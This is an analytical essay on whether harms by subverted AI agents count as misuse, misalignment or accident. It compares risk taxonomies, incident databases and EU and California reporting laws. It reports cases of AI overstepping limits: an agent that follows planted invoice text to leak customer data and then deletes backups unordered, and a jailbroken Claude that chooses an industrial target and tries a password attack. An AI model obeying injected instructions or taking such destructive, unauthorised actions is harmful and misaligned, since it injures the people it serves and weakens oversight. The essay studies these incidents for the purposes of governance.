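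Adding the developer to the story changed how people judged Brown, the user. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to test it properly. The 78 participants gave the developer a causal rating of 81.8, the AI 73.3 and Brown 38.1. Brown's rating fell from 50.9, although in this version he also went shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating didn't change significantly. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had found the danger in tests and released the system anyway. The 81 participants rated Brown at 85.7, the developer at 77.9 and the AI at 54.3.

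These results show how readily people assign causation and blame to an AI, but not whether they are right to do so. They also don't cover a subverted agent that causes harm its attacker didn't order. The stories describe Brown as malicious only when he orders the hacking, and in those stories the AI does just what he ordered. When the AI chooses the crime itself, Brown's request is innocent, and none of the stories mentions a jailbreak.

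The experiment therefore changed both who chose the crime and whether the user meant any harm. Brown's lower rating in the second story could reflect either change. To separate the two, a story could have Brown trick the AI into robbing one bank, and the AI then also empty accounts at a second bank he never mentioned. Participants rate Brown and the AI on separate scales, so they could rate both highly.

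## Should such a case be recorded as misuse, misalignment or accident?

People in an experiment can rate a human and an AI separately, but an investigator filling in an incident report may have to choose one category. If the firm records the invoice case as misuse, it will probably look for the attacker and tighten its filters, whereas if it records misalignment, it will expect the developer to retrain the model. The main classification schemes don't resolve this choice, because nobody designed them for an event that an outsider starts and the agent makes worse.

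### How the main schemes divide risks

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that AI risks were usually divided at the time into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. Accidents were harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". They objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, and they added a third category, structure, for the incentives and pressures behind that step.

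Their example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. An investigator who took the same view of the invoice case would ask why the firm let an agent that reads strangers' documents delete backups.

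In Google DeepMind's scheme, Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they need into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system "knows", a term they define very broadly. Behaviour is misaligned if the harm has an *intrinsic* reason, one that lies in the system or its training and that the designers wouldn't endorse. A reason is *extrinsic* if it lies in surroundings the system had no information about, as when an AI jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral.

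By this test, the deletion was misalignment if the agent could see that the folder held backups and its training had left it willing to delete them anyway. It doesn't matter whether the agent recognised the deletion as harmful. If someone had mislabelled the folder "temporary files", the deletion was a mistake.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an MIT database that collects risks from existing frameworks and codes their causes instead of naming a type. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Each risk gets one code for the entity that caused it (human, AI or other), one for intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and one for timing (before deployment, after it or other). "Other" covers unclear cases and, for the entity, harm that arises from humans and AI interacting. The frameworks attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI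 systems and 38% to humans.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Cyberattacks come under malicious use and unreliable agents under malfunctions, which the legal blog Inside Privacy summarises as systems failing or operating "outside intended parameters". Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, so neither the invoice case nor the Monterrey attack belongs there. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so anyone combining data from the two would have to check which meaning applies.

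### The invoice and Monterrey under each scheme

Chocron and colleagues classify harm by the intent of the person who deployed the agent, so they count prompt injection as unintentional harm, even though they call the outside attacker "the proximate cause". This classification suits their purpose of tracing agents to the accounts behind them, because an honest deployer won't try to hide from an investigator, whatever the attacker wanted. The same classification would be misleading in crime statistics, where a deliberate theft would appear as unintentional.

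The table applies each scheme's definitions to the two cases. Only Chocron and colleagues classified either case, listing the wider Mexican campaign as intentional harm.

| Scheme | Invoice: the leak | Invoice: the deletion | Monterrey: the password attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Misuse |
| Shah and colleagues | Closest to misuse | Misalignment or mistake | Misuse, perhaps with misalignment |
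| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI or other, intent disputed, after deployment | Human, AI or other, intentional, after deployment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malicious use |
| Chocron and colleagues | Unintentional | Unintentional | Intentional |

Coders could disagree even about whether the leak was misuse. Shah and colleagues define misuse as something a user does, and the clerk who used the agent was innocent. But they compare their definition to an older one of "malicious use", which also covers someone who compromises an AI system to undermine another party's security. A coder who follows the older definition would therefore record the leak as misuse, while one who reads "user" strictly would not.

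The deletion is harder to classify. In Slattery and colleagues' scheme, a harm is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but the definition doesn't specify whose goal. The agent deleted the folder on purpose to make space, so a coder who considers the agent's goal will choose "intentional", while one who considers the attacker's goal will choose "unintentional" because the attacker never thought about backups. Either coder could also attribute the deletion to the interaction between human and AI, which changes the entity code to "other".

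The Monterrey incident is hard to classify mainly because the published accounts don't establish whether the intruder approved the password attack. There is good reason to add misalignment to the record if Claude went ahead alone, but little reason if the intruder approved the attack. Chocron and colleagues' scheme would hide this difference. It lists overreach and harmful intermediate goals only as failures of agents with honest deployers, so it counts whatever a jailbroken agent adds to a crime as part of its deployer's intentional harm.

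Nobody knows how often trained coders would disagree about such cases. One reviewer coded each risk in the MIT repository, consulting the team where relevant, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether independent users would choose the same codes. Carro and Lagnado's first experiment offers a hint. Fifty people read the story in which the AI chose to hack the bank and rated the user's causal role at 42 out of 100 on average, but the standard deviation was 33, so many ratings were far from that average.

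Their reasons differed too. About 26% of the explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm. The participants were members of the public using a sliding scale, and written coding rules would probably reduce the spread. But they knew from the story exactly what the user and the AI had done, which investigators of real attacks seldom know.

### The case for a single label

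Giving each incident a single label makes counting simple. The categories add up to 100%, and a regulator can see whether misuse is rising faster than misalignment. It also gives one team responsibility for the remedy, which differs by category. Shah and colleagues would address misuse by restricting and monitoring access to dangerous capabilities, and misalignment through better training and oversight, with safeguards that treat the model as an untrusted insider. For mistakes, they suggest ordinary safety engineering, such as checking what an agent plans to do before it acts. If a report lists all three labels, each team may leave the work to the others.

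But a single label can also lead to the wrong remedy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but the accounts agent raises the same problem on a small scale. If the firm records only misalignment, the developer might train the agent to follow its orders more strictly. That could save the next firm's backups, but it would also make the agent more reliable at stealing for an attacker. If the firm records only misuse, the developer might only improve the filter for hidden text, which would not stop an agent from deleting backups during ordinary work.

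The word "accident" is also a problem because some people take it to mean that nobody was to blame, while others use it for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and still blame Boeing. A deployer that carelessly gave an agent too many permissions could use the label to suggest that the harm was bad luck.

If a form allows only one label, "misuse" is the most practical choice for a subverted agent, because the person classifying the case already has evidence of a successful attack but often cannot establish the agent's reasons. However, the figures on misalignment will then omit the harm the attacker did not order.

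### Recording several factors without counting twice

For cases that span more than one of their risk areas, Shah and colleagues recommend combining the remedies for each. A record that follows this advice would list every factor that applies. This makes incidents harder to total. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents with subverted agents, and in 20 of them the agent also caused harm through its own overreach, which the coders label misalignment.

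| How the analyst counts | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| One label per incident, for the attack that started it | 100% | 0% |
| Several labels, as a share of all 120 labels | 83% | 17% |
| Several labels, as a share of all 100 incidents | 100% | 20% |

The middle row is the most misleading, because it suggests that 17% of the incidents involved no misuse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses this method for types of harm in the OECD's incident monitor, dividing by the total number of harm labels. The report states its method, so a careful reader can avoid the error. The last row is better for subverted agents, because it shows how many of the 100 incidents involved each factor. Its percentages total more than 100%, which is correct when factors overlap.

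Another option is to record what the agent did and leave intent out. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, looks for warning signs such as deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, and grades incidents from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigns Level 2 to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, because the behaviour had reached real systems and several signs indicated the same problem.

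Those incidents had no attacker. If applied to a hijacked agent, the method would let an investigator record the deletion without guessing at anyone's state of mind. But a hijacked agent and one that misbehaved on its own could receive the same grade, so the record would also need to show whether there was an attack. IST notes that the companies and the institute disclosed different amounts of detail, and asks what a standard form should contain. It also wants to see the prompts, which would help to distinguish a model's behaviour from the effects of limits that people specified badly.

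### Splitting one incident into stages

An investigator could instead label each step of the incident separately. This works well for the invoice case. The agent exported the list because the attacker ordered it, so that step is misuse. It deleted the backups in a separate step that nobody ordered, so that step is misalignment or a mistake. Each label leads to a sensible remedy, and the incident still has a single ID in the database.

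Labelling each step of the incident separately works partly for Monterrey. The data theft and Claude's discovery of the server are separate steps with fairly clear labels. The password attack is also a separate step, but dividing up the incident can't show whether the intruder approved it.

The method fails when a single step both carries out the attacker's order and reflects the agent's own choice. At the Australian energy utility, the upload that was meant to change the firewall's settings also took it offline, so no later step contains only the harm the attacker did not order. The attack on online shops may have the same problem, if one cleanup command removed the intruder's traces as ordered and also destroyed the shop's data.

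Recording each harm separately solves part of this problem. The outage gets its own row even though it shares a step with the change the attacker ordered.

| Harm or attempt | Did the attacker order it? | How the safeguards failed | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice: leak | Yes | Prompt injection | Customer list stolen |
| Invoice: deletion | No | Prompt injection | Backups lost |
| Mexican campaign: data theft | Yes | Jailbreak | Government data stolen |
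| Monterrey: password attack | Unknown | Jailbreak | None |
| Australian utility: outage | Probably not | Probably a jailbreak | Firewall offline |

It is important to include "unknown" as an option, because a coder who has to choose yes or no will make up an answer when the evidence is missing. Some harms are still hard to divide between the attacker and the agent. If an attacker orders an agent to do as much damage as it can, and the agent targets the backups, both the order and the choice of target contribute to the loss. The record should state that the attacker ordered damage and the agent chose the target. Even a complete record doesn't show how much of the harm each one caused, because that depends on comparisons that no incident form contains.

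### What the incident databases would keep

The OECD's monitor, which collects press reports about AI, covers the Monterrey attack in *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). The entry labels the whole event an "AI Incident" because the hackers stole data from government systems. According to the explanation, which the monitor marks as AI-generated, the failure to reach the industrial systems "does not negate" that harm. The entry lists the harm type as "public interest" and has no field for intent.

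The entry is reasonable as a record of the theft, but it describes the AI as guiding the hackers' attacks and leaves out that Claude picked the industrial target, which was what most interested Dragos. If the monitor gave the password attack its own entry, the attack would probably be classed as a "hazard", the OECD's term for an event that could plausibly have led to harm. Claude's contribution would then be easier to find, but one campaign would appear twice unless the entries were linked.

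The AI Incident Database, a separate nonprofit project, groups reports of the same event under one number and lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. In the invoice case, the firm would be both deployer and harmed party, and the person who planted the text would not clearly fit any of these roles. Both databases depend heavily on publicity, so a firm that quietly restores its systems may never appear in either.

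### What the law would require companies to report

Legal reporting duties mostly depend on the damage, not on whether the case is labelled misuse, misalignment or accident. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Makers of high-risk AI systems will have a similar duty to report to national authorities once the rules for those systems apply. A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

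The leak might qualify as a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, because it exposed personal data. The deletion would qualify only if lost files counted as serious harm to property, which is uncertain. A failed password attack like the one at Monterrey would not count as disruption of infrastructure. The developer's report might therefore describe the leak and barely mention what the agent added.

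EU data protection law would cover more of the invoice case. A firm must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Breaches include accidental or unlawful destruction of personal data as well as unauthorised disclosure, so one notification could include the leak and, if the backups held personal data, the deletion. But the AI Office might then hold a report from the developer while the data protection authority held one from the firm, and adding the two bodies' figures together would count the same event twice.

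California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, harm from catastrophic risks (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls. Neither the invoice case nor the Monterrey case comes close to qualifying. If a subverted agent had hurt people by cutting off a city's water, the developer would have had to decide whether "loss of control" covers an agent that is obeying a criminal.

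California's older law on data breaches applies when someone acquires certain personal information, such as names together with bank details, without authorisation. If the stolen list contained such details, the firm would have to tell its customers about the leak, but not about the backups, because nobody acquired anything when the agent deleted them.
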